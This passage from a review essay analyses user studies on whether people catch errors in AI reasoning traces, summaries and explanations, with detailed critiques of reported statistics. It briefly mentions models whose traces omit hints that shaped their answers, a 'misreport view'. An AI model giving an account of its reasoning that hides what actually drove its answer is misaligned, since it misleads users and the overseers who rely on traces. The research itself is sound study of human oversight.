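| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format beat plain text on both kinds of accuracy, but the differences among the three in judging solutions could be due to chance. The differences in time could also be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents the interactive formats as faster. Zhou and colleagues also print the same overall test result for judgements, step identification and time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce the same figure, so some of these results are probably misprints. The separate comparisons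 between pairs of formats are more reliable.

A more serious problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained errors. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than the average for any format. The experiment therefore barely measures how often students reject sound solutions, and a format that only made readers more suspicious would have raised their scores. The researchers chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring people, and they acknowledge the imbalance.

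However, suspicion alone wouldn't help students identify the step with the error. The formats differed most on that task, with the graph leading plain text by 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that layout can make an error easier to find. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that interactive formats promote appropriate reliance, because the students were asked to find errors and didn't have to decide whether to use an answer.

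The experiment also can't show which feature helped. The list of key figures alone might have been enough, since it lets a reader notice that a solution uses 12 where the problem gives 10. University students can solve school maths problems unaided, so some may have worked out the answer first and then looked for the step that departed from it. A reader who needs the assistant because the problem is too hard can't do that.

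### Finding a way through a long trace

A seven-step solution fits on one screen, but a reasoning model's raw trace may run to many pages. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a system that divides a trace from DeepSeek R1 into phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro labels and summarises the phases. The reader starts with the summaries and can open any of them to read the original text. One display shows the phases as blocks, and another puts them on a timeline where longer phases take up more space.

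Eighteen people each studied three traces, one as raw text and one in each display. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1 with raw text. Their median effort rating fell from 20.5 with raw text to 12.5 with the blocks. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the displays to raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". They took about the same time in every condition.

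Some of the gains in understanding are less impressive than they look. When asked how much of the trace was spent on rechecking, people were typically off by 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with the displays, but the displays showed them the figure. Finding where the model became confident of its answer required more reading, and 13 people got it right with the blocks, 11 with raw text and only 8 with the timeline.

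The study provides little evidence about calibrated trust because the problems were so easy. One asked how many clips Natalia sold if 48 friends bought one in April and she sold half as many in May, and readers can add 48 and 24 without consulting a trace. Participants correctly judged the model's answer in 17 of 18 cases with raw text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the blocks, so a display could hardly have improved their accuracy. Their median confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 in every condition.

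People may be more likely to believe a trace that is easier to follow. Some participants said that seeing the model check itself repeatedly made them doubt it, but most linked a clearer view of the reasoning with greater confidence. That confidence would be a good result if they were also better at spotting wrong answers, but the neat summaries may only have reassured them. Felder and colleagues don't claim that the trace shows what happened inside the model, so a misleading trace would still mislead readers even if it were well organised.

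### Marking suspect steps

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) aimed to give readers a better idea of where to look when checking a trace. (This is not the team that ran the hiring experiment.) They began with an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, who read a trace containing errors and described how they checked it.

Some of the nine participants started with the model's plan, some started with its main assumptions or results, and some looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. Many found the trace too long. Several lost track of how the premises connected to the conclusions when the model went back and revised its work, and some left the trace to look things up. With nine participants, mostly researchers and engineers, the study can suggest what a tool needs, but not how common these difficulties are among other users.

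The resulting system, ReasonDiag, looks for errors in four stages:

1. It splits the trace into sentences, and a language model sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
2. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which each remaining sentence depends.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims. ReasonDiag flags a sentence if the evidence contradicts it, if sources disagree or if the search finds nothing.
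4. A language model translates each conclusion and its premises into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. A single unstated assumption is enough to trigger a flag.

Suppose a trace gives 1992 as the year the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit, then subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find how long ago that was. The launch was in 1990, so the fact check should flag the date. The subtraction should pass the logic test because it follows from its premise, but the display outlines it in red to show that it rests on an error. The reader can follow the red lines back to the date and see the evidence against it.

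To test the flags, the researchers had people label the errors in 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. Averaged over the traces, ReasonDiag caught 80.1 per cent of the errors, but only 30.6 per cent of its flags were correct. A much simpler method, in which GPT-5 judged each sentence from a standard prompt, caught 65.8 per cent of the errors, and 43.2 per cent of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag did worst on a trace with 154 checkable sentences, where it caught every error but only about one flag in 20 was correct. When it misjudged an early step, it often also flagged the steps that followed, which accounted for 44 per cent of its false alarms.

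Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, because it can send the reader back to search the whole trace, while a false alarm costs one extra check. An invented trace with 100 checkable sentences, 10 of them wrong, shows what that choice involves. At the average rates, the two methods would give roughly these results:

| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 with a standard prompt |
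|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged | 26 | 15 |
| Flagged sentences that are wrong | 8 | 6 or 7 |
| Wrong sentences left unflagged | 2 | 3 or 4 |

A reader who checks only the sentences ReasonDiag flags reads 26 sentences instead of 100. But 18 of the 26 are fine, and a reader who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop taking the flags seriously.

The opposite risk is that readers trust the tool and so stop doubting the model. Marking some sentences red suggests that the others are correct. In the invented trace, about 3 per cent of the unflagged sentences are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all sentences, so readers have some reason to trust them more. However, one of the two missed errors could decide the answer. ReasonDiag shows the evidence or premises behind each flag, so readers can question it, but they have no such explanation to check when the tool misses an error.

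Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on a subtraction problem and a baseball question, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. Nobody used plain text for comparison, and the study reports ratings, comments and two detailed cases, not counts of the errors people found. These results therefore don't support the paper's statement that the system works better than reading plain text. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

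### Making people think before they accept

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to avoid basing a diagnosis on a first impression. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such methods also keep people from accepting bad advice from an AI.

The analysis covers 199 people in the United States, recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of how far each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. A quarter of the time the AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. The researchers compared three forcing designs:

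- People could see the AI's suggestion only by clicking a button.
- People made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Other participants either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Some of the latter group also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

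| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think before taking the AI's advice cut overreliance by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people with no AI. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, which should have added almost 5 points to overall accuracy. But overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. These figures are rough because the published averages include statistical adjustments, but they suggest that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

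The designs may also put people off. Participants who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use the system often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between what works and what people will accept. However, although people found the forcing designs clearly more complex, on average they rated them only slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and for wanting to use them (3.62 against 3.78). Both differences could be due to chance. Liking a display was a poor guide to its value in the study by Lim and colleagues too, where the most popular format made planted errors harder to locate.

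Forcing may help some people more than others. The researchers measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people high on this scale correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. Those low on the scale improved only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. On the easier task of choosing which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, so the difference between them may depend on how hard the task is.

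### Less reliance without better judgement

Forcing people to think about AI advice is useful only if it helps them reject wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 participants, who answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw GPT-4o's advice, and answered again, and they could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

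A control group saw GPT-4o's answer and explanation without changes. The other participants saw one of three altered versions:

- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the assistant might not know the full context.
- The highlighted version marked in pink or red the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to do that themselves.

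Bo and colleagues used the two reliance rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, and combined them in one ratio:

Appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

Anna switched to the assistant's answer in 90 per cent of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, so she would score 1, the value for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. A higher ratio is better, but it can also rise just because a person becomes more cautious. If someone goes from following 80 per cent of good advice and 60 per cent of bad advice to following 60 per cent of the good and 40 per cent of the bad, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5. But d′, which measures how well the person tells good advice from bad, falls from 0.59 to 0.51.

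Even on this forgiving measure, the altered versions mostly failed. On the LSAT questions, all three made people better at resisting bad advice. Highlighting and implicit answers also appeared to make people follow good advice less often, and neither clearly improved the ratio. The disclaimer improved the ratio because people followed bad advice less often and good advice more often. On the jars, no version improved the ratio. Implicit answers did the most to make people keep their own estimates when the advice was bad, but under the loosest definition of reliance, which counted any movement towards the advice, they also made people ignore good advice more often.

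The altered versions did not significantly change accuracy on either task. Across all groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0 per cent before the advice to 46.1 per cent after it. It would have reached 62.1 per cent if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so they had little sense of which decisions were wrong.

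The one-sentence reminder helped on only one of the two tasks, and each participant answered just four questions. It is still appealing because it takes almost no effort to add, and Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which warnings reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a message they see every time. Implicit answers took people significantly longer to work through. Some may have kept their own estimate of the jellybeans to avoid the arithmetic, which would lower reliance without any judgement of the advice.

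Every participant, including those in the control group, had to answer first, which is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. This experiment therefore measures only what other help adds to answering first. People who ask an assistant a question without trying it themselves might gain more from a warning, or might take even less notice of it.

A general fall in reliance is the reverse of the persuasion effect, so people lose more right answers than they gain when the assistant is right more often than they are. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore understate how many right answers people would lose by being cautious with an accurate assistant. Designers could limit pauses and warnings to the answers most likely to be wrong, but they would first need a reliable way to identify those answers.

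## Which errors in the steps readers catch and which they miss

The four views imply different things about mistakes in the steps. If the checking view is right, readers should notice most flaws and trust the system less when they do. If the persuasion view is right, flaws should matter little as long as the text sounds confident or the conclusion seems right. Under the assisted-checking view, readers should find more flaws if someone tells them what to look for. The misreport view mainly concerns what the steps leave out, which may be hardest for readers to see.

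### One argument, four versions

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle lying across the ramp outside a library. An assistant judges that leaving it there was wrong, and gives one of these arguments.

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Sound | The bicycle lies across the ramp. Wheelchair users need the ramp to get in. It is wrong to shut people out for one's own convenience. So leaving the bicycle there was wrong. |
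| Missing premise | The bicycle lies across the ramp. It is wrong to shut people out for one's own convenience. So leaving the bicycle there was wrong. |
| Contradiction | The bicycle lies across the ramp. The ramp is clear, so wheelchair users can get in. It is wrong to shut people out for one's own convenience. So leaving the bicycle there was wrong. |
| Invented fact | The bicycle lies across the ramp. A woman in a wheelchair is waiting at the bottom. Wheelchair users need the ramp to get in. It is wrong to shut people out for one's own convenience. So leaving the bicycle there was wrong. |

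A reader can catch the contradiction from the text alone, by remembering the first sentence while reading the second. To catch the invented woman, the reader has to compare the text with the photograph. That is easy when the two are side by side and much harder when the reader has no source to check.

The missing premise leaves readers with nothing to compare, so they have to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it isn't there. Most would probably supply the premise without realizing it, because they know what ramps are for. This does no harm if the premise is true. But if the library has another step-free entrance, they have filled the gap with a false claim that the assistant never made.

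### What 800 people noticed

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested all three flaws on arguments of this kind. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the 2026 revision. They used 400 everyday scenarios, each with an image, a short description and a label showing whether most annotators found the action acceptable. For each scenario, GPT-4 wrote one step-by-step argument for the majority's verdict and one for the opposite. The researchers checked all 800 arguments and regenerated any that failed.

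To create the flaws, the researchers had a model pick a sentence that the verdict depended on. They then deleted this sentence, rewrote it to conflict with an earlier one, or added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

The 800 participants were crowd workers in the United States. Each saw one scenario, with one argument and one verdict, and answered three questions:

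- Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error? (yes or no)
- How much do you agree with the final judgement? (1 to 7)
- Would you trust this system to make similar judgements without human review? (1 to 7)

The table shows how many people reported an error and the d′ calculated from each rate, counting reports of errors in sound arguments as false alarms.

| Argument | Reported an error | d′ |
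|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | n/a |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

If a reader with these d′ values saw a sound argument beside a flawed one, they would identify the flawed one about 85 per cent of the time if the flaw was a contradiction or an invented detail, and about 70 per cent of the time if it was a missing premise. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Because each participant judged only one argument, the values describe the group, not individual readers.

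People therefore caught most of the visible flaws, as the checking view predicts, though being asked about errors probably made them more alert than in everyday use. Invented details may also be harder to catch in other tasks, because these participants could check the steps against the image, while someone who asks an assistant about tax law has no such reference for spotting a made-up rule.

Readers can spot contradictions without consulting outside material, and noticing one can prompt them to look further. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT's output included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. Participants who noticed such conflicts often asked follow-up questions. One saw ChatGPT change the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of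 questions.

### Whether trust ignores the flaws

In Park and colleagues' study, mean trust on a seven-point scale was 3.23 for sound arguments and 2.22 for arguments with invented details. These figures only partly fit their conclusion that users often equate trust with agreement and keep relying on a system even when its reasoning is flawed, because trust was lower when the arguments were flawed.

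The 2025 version of the paper also cites a correlation of −0.45 between reporting an error and trusting the system. But well-calibrated readers would produce a negative correlation too, because finding a mistake is a reason to trust the system less. The correlation between agreement and trust was much stronger, at 0.82. This may not be a fault either, because in a moral case a reader's own opinion of the verdict may be the best evidence they have about whether the system judges well.

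In the revised paper, people who reported the flaw in a flawed argument had a mean trust of 1.99, while those who missed it had a mean of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound arguments. This is what one would expect if people lower their trust in response to the errors they notice.

The gap of 1.13 points probably overstates the effect of noticing an error. People were more likely to report an error when the verdict was wrong, and a wrong verdict lowers trust by itself. Based on the rates for each verdict, about 60 per cent of those who reported the error had seen a wrong verdict, compared with 36 per cent of those who missed it. That difference alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.4 points. People who are wary of AI may also look harder for errors and give lower ratings.

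People most often accepted flawed reasoning when a premise was missing. In 27.5 per cent of these cases, they missed the flaw and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for invented details. The paper's appendix uses the same definition but reports higher rates for missing premises, 42 per cent when the verdict was right and 35 per cent when it was wrong, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

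### When the reader agrees with the verdict

A reader who likes the conclusion may not look closely at the assistant's reasoning. Park and colleagues could measure this effect directly because they assigned right verdicts (those matching the majority label) and wrong ones at random.

| Argument | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
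|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | n/a | n/a | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing premise | 31% | 48% | 1.25 | 0.56 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.88 | 1.53 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 1.78 | 1.39 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People missed many more flaws when the verdict was right. Nearly half missed a contradiction, compared with 18 per cent when the verdict was wrong. Based on detection rates alone, people seem less likely to notice bad reasoning when they accept its conclusion.

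When the verdict was right, people also reported far fewer errors in sound arguments (false alarms), and d′ was higher for every type of flaw. A right verdict made them less likely to object to any argument, but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The 4 per cent figure represents only about four people, so the d′ values based on it are rough. If eight people had objected instead, d′ for missing premises would be 0.91, still above the 0.56 for wrong verdicts.

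Some of the false alarms about wrong verdicts may have been fair objections. Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, so a "sound" argument for a wrong verdict must contain a premise worth doubting or leave out something that matters. If people were objecting to those flaws, they judged the arguments better than the d′ values suggest. This possibility weakens any claim that agreement improves discrimination, but it still doesn't support the claim that agreement eliminates it.

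The revised paper is more cautious than its abstract and states that its findings do not show that agreement makes people pay less attention. Reluctance to object can still do harm, because a reader who agrees with a wrong answer is probably just as slow to object to the reasoning behind it, when an objection would be most useful. The experiment provides little evidence about such readers because most participants shared the majority's opinion. Their mean agreement with sound arguments was 5.86 for right verdicts and 2.54 for wrong ones.

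### Why missing premises are hard to see

Part of the difficulty may come from the wording of the question. Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and many people wouldn't apply those words to an unstated premise, since everyday arguments routinely leave out what the speaker thinks the listener already knows. Someone who supplied the purpose of the ramp in the library argument and answered "no error" would have understood the argument. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered some of the deleted sentences too obvious to mention.

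Even careful checkers disagree about what an argument needs to spell out. When the researchers checked the arguments meant to be sound, they disagreed mostly about borderline omissions.

The experiment also removed a clue that readers might otherwise use, because the text around each deleted sentence was edited to read smoothly. Real traces can be rougher. In the survey that Chen and colleagues ran before building ReasonDiag, one experienced user complained that some steps "make abrupt jumps". A summary of a trace is more like the arguments in the experiment, because the model writing it can smooth over a gap that was obvious in the original.

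High detection rates from other studies may not extend to missing premises. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants usually noticed that a trace was flawed, though in some formats they often blamed the wrong step. But the researchers planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises. No trace had a missing step, even though participants could choose "Missing reasoning step" as a label.

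Models also fail to acknowledge hints, and these omissions are probably harder to spot than missing premises. A careful reader can find a missing premise by asking what the conclusion depends on, but a trace that leaves out a hint may have no gap in its argument, as in the mortgage example.

### Confident and hesitant wording

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the arguments sounded. Without changing the content, GPT-4 added words such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" to make a confident version, and "might" and "perhaps" to make a hedged one. In the library example, wheelchair users would "clearly" need the ramp in one version and "possibly" need it in the other. The versions differed in length by about 1.5 tokens on average.

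| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers reported errors significantly less often when the wording was confident, but wording did not significantly affect their agreement or trust. Park and colleagues infer that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. They describe the reporting rates in the table as averages over the three types of flaw, but those types average 58 per cent, well above any rate in the table. The rates are consistent with the other results only if they also include the sound arguments, which lower the average to about 48 per cent.

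The column therefore mixes real detections with false alarms. Confident wording could have made people worse at telling flawed arguments from sound ones, or it could have made them less willing to object to any argument, as a correct verdict did. The drop was largest for missing premises, which is some evidence for the first explanation, but without d′ for each tone, it isn't clear how much of the effect it accounts for.

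Confident wording cut error reports by 6.5 percentage points compared with neutral wording, but trust ratings stayed steady. People who missed a flaw trusted the system about 1.1 points more than those who reported one, so the drop in reports would be expected to raise average trust by only about 0.07 points (0.065 × 1.1). The margin of error on each mean was nearly 0.2 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise that small.

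Other experiments did find an effect on trust, including the one by Sun and colleagues, where a closing sentence about certainty changed both trust and acceptance. Their participants each saw confident, uncertain and unmarked versions and could compare them, whereas Park's participants each saw one argument in a single tone. An explicit "I am confident in my reasoning" is also harder to overlook than a few adverbs. And people who already have an opinion about a moral question may care less how sure the assistant sounds than people checking an unfamiliar fact.

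### How AI models did on the same task

A second model might notice missing premises that people overlook. Park and colleagues gave the arguments and images to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like people, the models found missing premises hardest to detect. Depending on the model, they caught 30 to 68 per cent of missing premises, compared with 50 to 88 per cent of invented details and 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions.

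The checks were also inconsistent. The researchers ran the check five times on each of 50 arguments for each type of error. The checks caught contradictions every time and invented details 95.6 per cent of the time, but missing premises only 28.4 per cent of the time. In more than half of the arguments with a missing premise, all five checks failed to catch it.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In one version, the researchers asked the model only whether there was an error. In another, they defined the three types of flaw, and in a third they also told the model to look for a missing premise.

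| Instruction to the model | False alarms on sound arguments | Missing premises detected | d′ for missing premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | 20% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the three flaws | 20% | 79% | 1.65 |
| Also look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |

Definitions more than doubled the detection rate without adding false alarms. When also told to look for missing premises, the model found a few more, but it objected to half of the sound arguments, so it got worse at distinguishing sound arguments from flawed ones. It also caught fewer contradictions and invented details.

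This is encouraging for the assisted-checking view, but prompting a checker to look for one kind of fault can make the checker see that fault where there is none. It is unclear whether definitions would help people as much, because every human participant answered the general question. An experiment with the same arguments could easily test this.

### How often real traces leave things out

Missing premises matter more if they are common. Park and colleagues collected explanations from the six models for 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. They report that omissions were the most common type, accounting for 56 to 68 per cent of the explanations they profiled, and conclude that people are worst at noticing the flaw that occurs most often.

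The evidence that omissions are common is weaker than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper, only 23 per cent of GPT-5.2's explanations contained an error of any kind. The figures could both be right if omissions made up 56 to 68 per cent of the errors, rather than appearing in that share of the explanations. In that case, GPT-5.2 left out a needed premise in roughly one explanation in seven.

Even the 23 per cent figure may be too high. The labelling instructions produced false alarms on 20 per cent of the arguments that people had checked and found sound. At that rate, about a fifth of a batch with no errors would be flagged, so false alarms alone could explain most of the 23 per cent. Two human annotators reviewed some of the labels, with 92 per cent agreement, which gives the labels some support. Omissions plausibly outnumber other flaws, but their true rate is uncertain.

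The paper's claim that models overuse confident language has a similar weakness. Words expressing certainty appeared in roughly 35 to 50 per cent of the models' outputs, and hedges in 24 to 48 per cent. But two of the three prompts used to get these figures asked the model to state how certain it was.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of real errors in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* Graduates in relevant subjects annotated 1,236 long traces from early reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose traces that were likely to contain mistakes, so the data show which errors occur but not how often models make them. In maths, faulty reasoning made up 25.3 per cent of the errors, misunderstandings of the problem 15.7 per cent and miscalculations 15.4 per cent. In physics, chemistry and biology, misunderstandings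 were the most common error, at 20.4 per cent, and errors of knowledge made up 17.3 per cent.

A reader can redo a calculation using only the trace, but recognizing a factual error requires information from outside it. The same person might therefore check an assistant's arithmetic well and its chemistry poorly, even if both traces had the same number of steps.

### Long traces and early mistakes

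Less evidence exists on how the length of a trace affects which errors people notice. The traces that He and colleagues collected averaged 4,418 tokens, while those in the study by Lim and colleagues had about four steps. In He and colleagues' traces, an average of 27 per cent of the sections were redundant. About 68 per cent of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work were useless, so a visible self-check usually did not mean that the model had corrected anything.

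GPT-4 Turbo, the best model that He and colleagues tested, scored 40.8 per cent at finding the faulty sections. The score combines the share of faulty sections that the model found with the share of its flagged sections that were faulty. Current models may do much better. The study didn't test whether people without expert training could find the errors.

People seem likely to overlook more errors in longer traces, since the experienced users in the ReasonDiag survey often lost track of the reasoning. Two experiments with people varied length, but neither measured this. The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues compared one line of argument with three, but the arguments contained no planted errors. Palod and colleagues found that full traces and summaries both made it harder to spot wrong answers, but they asked people about the answers, not the steps.

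Where an error falls could also affect whether readers catch it. If an early step is wrong, like the launch date in the Hubble example, a reader who checks only whether each step follows from the one before will find nothing wrong with the later steps. An error in the last step has no later steps to make it look normal, but a tired reader may stop before reaching it. Lim and colleagues note that position may matter, but neither they nor Park and colleagues compared early errors with late ones.

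## Whether shown steps sharpen judgement or only raise acceptance

Under the checking view, readers who see the steps should accept fewer wrong answers, which would raise discrimination (d′). Under the persuasion view, they should accept more, which would show up as a change in acceptance bias (c). Steps can affect both measures at once. Under the assisted-checking view, a display that also argues against the answer should help readers more.

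### Exam problems that most readers can't solve

Palod and colleagues tested these predictions with physics, chemistry and maths problems from JEE-Bench, a test set built from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted readers who couldn't work out the answers themselves. About 25 people, recruited online, saw each of five displays. Each person judged eight answers from an AI, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

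The last two columns of the table are arithmetic from the two acceptance rates, not results that the paper reports.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
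| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw a trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They also warn that traces and summaries can hinder the detection of wrong answers, but people who saw either one accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. False trust, the measure that gives the paper its title, was worst among people who saw only the answer.

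The trace raised discrimination about as much as the two-sided display did, but the two differed in response bias (c). If trace readers had kept the same c as people who saw only answers, they would have accepted about 68 per cent of the right answers and 46 per cent of the wrong ones, nearly the same as the two-sided group. The trace seems to have made people both better at judging answers and more willing to accept them, and for wrong answers the two effects cancelled out. If the numbers can be trusted, both views are partly right about traces.

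### How firm the differences are

Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. d′ was 0.41 higher with the trace than with the answer alone, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. It was 0.38 higher with the two-sided display, with a similar interval, and both intervals include zero. These estimates treat the judgements as independent, which is only roughly true because each person made eight. An experiment would need roughly 80 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 0.41.

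The paper's significance tests compare every other display with the two-sided one, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions. Two of the results on judging answers are significant. Compared with people who saw the two-sided display, those who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging it correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and those who saw only an argument in its favour had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017). The two-sided display did not differ significantly from the trace on overall accuracy (p = 0.93), on wrong answers (p = 0.14) or on right ones (p = 0.07).

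Even the two significant results are fragile, because both intervals include zero in the paper's simpler comparisons of the same rates. A model that allows for hard questions and cautious people can detect effects that a simple comparison misses, but a finding that depends on the choice of method should be replicated.

The choice of questions is another weakness. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so half of each group's judgements of wrong answers concern just two problems. If the trace for one of them looked muddled, that alone could have changed the result.

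### When the AI is usually right

The next table applies the same acceptance rates to an invented set of 100 answers, of which 90 are right instead of 50.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4 | 5.4 | 9.1% | 59 |
| Reasoning trace | 67.5 | 5.4 | 7.4% | 72 |
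| Reasoning summary | 59.4 | 5.1 | 7.9% | 64 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.6 | 5.8 | 8.0% | 71 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.9 | 4.7 | 7.1% | 66 |

False trust falls below 10 per cent for every display, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 6.4 points to about 2. The ranking by correct decisions changes more. The trace and the two-sided display tie at about 60 per cent when half the answers are wrong, but the trace leads by six decisions when a tenth are wrong. In that case, even the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers, beats the two-sided display.

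This follows from how the two rates combine:

Correct decisions = share of AI answers that are right × acceptance of right answers + share that are wrong × rejection of wrong answers

On these rates, the trace yields more correct decisions than the two-sided display whenever the AI is right more than about 49 per cent of the time. Which display is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the more accurate AI, trace readers accept 6.6 more right answers and 0.7 more wrong ones, so the two-sided display is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about nine times the harm of rejecting a right one. That could easily be the case for a drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation.

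This assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed, and they probably wouldn't. People who learn that an assistant is reliable tend to accept more of its answers, and someone who accepted everything from the more accurate AI would make 90 correct decisions, more than in any row of the table. A better AI's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower discrimination.

### Arguments on both sides

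Palod and colleagues produced the two-sided display by asking a model for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect, in up to 250 words each. One problem was an integral that the AI had solved correctly. The case for the answer gave the method and the result. The case against it listed slips someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of a half, without claiming that the AI had made any of them. A reader who can't do the integral might still notice that the objections are all hypothetical. If the answer were wrong, the case against it might list a real error, and the contrast between the two cases could then inform even a reader who can't follow the mathematics.

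The idea of showing people arguments for and against a claim is older than reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true, with 16 people per display. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by citing proposals for future missions as if they were visits, and by stating that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Readers could spot the second error by noticing that 14 is more than 13.

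Two-sided explanations reduced overreliance on wrong explanations in that experiment, but they did not make people significantly more accurate than the Wikipedia passages alone did. Part of the reduction may have occurred because the one-sided explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, while people who saw both sides had no verdict to defer to. Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen in every condition, so their comparison does not have this confound.

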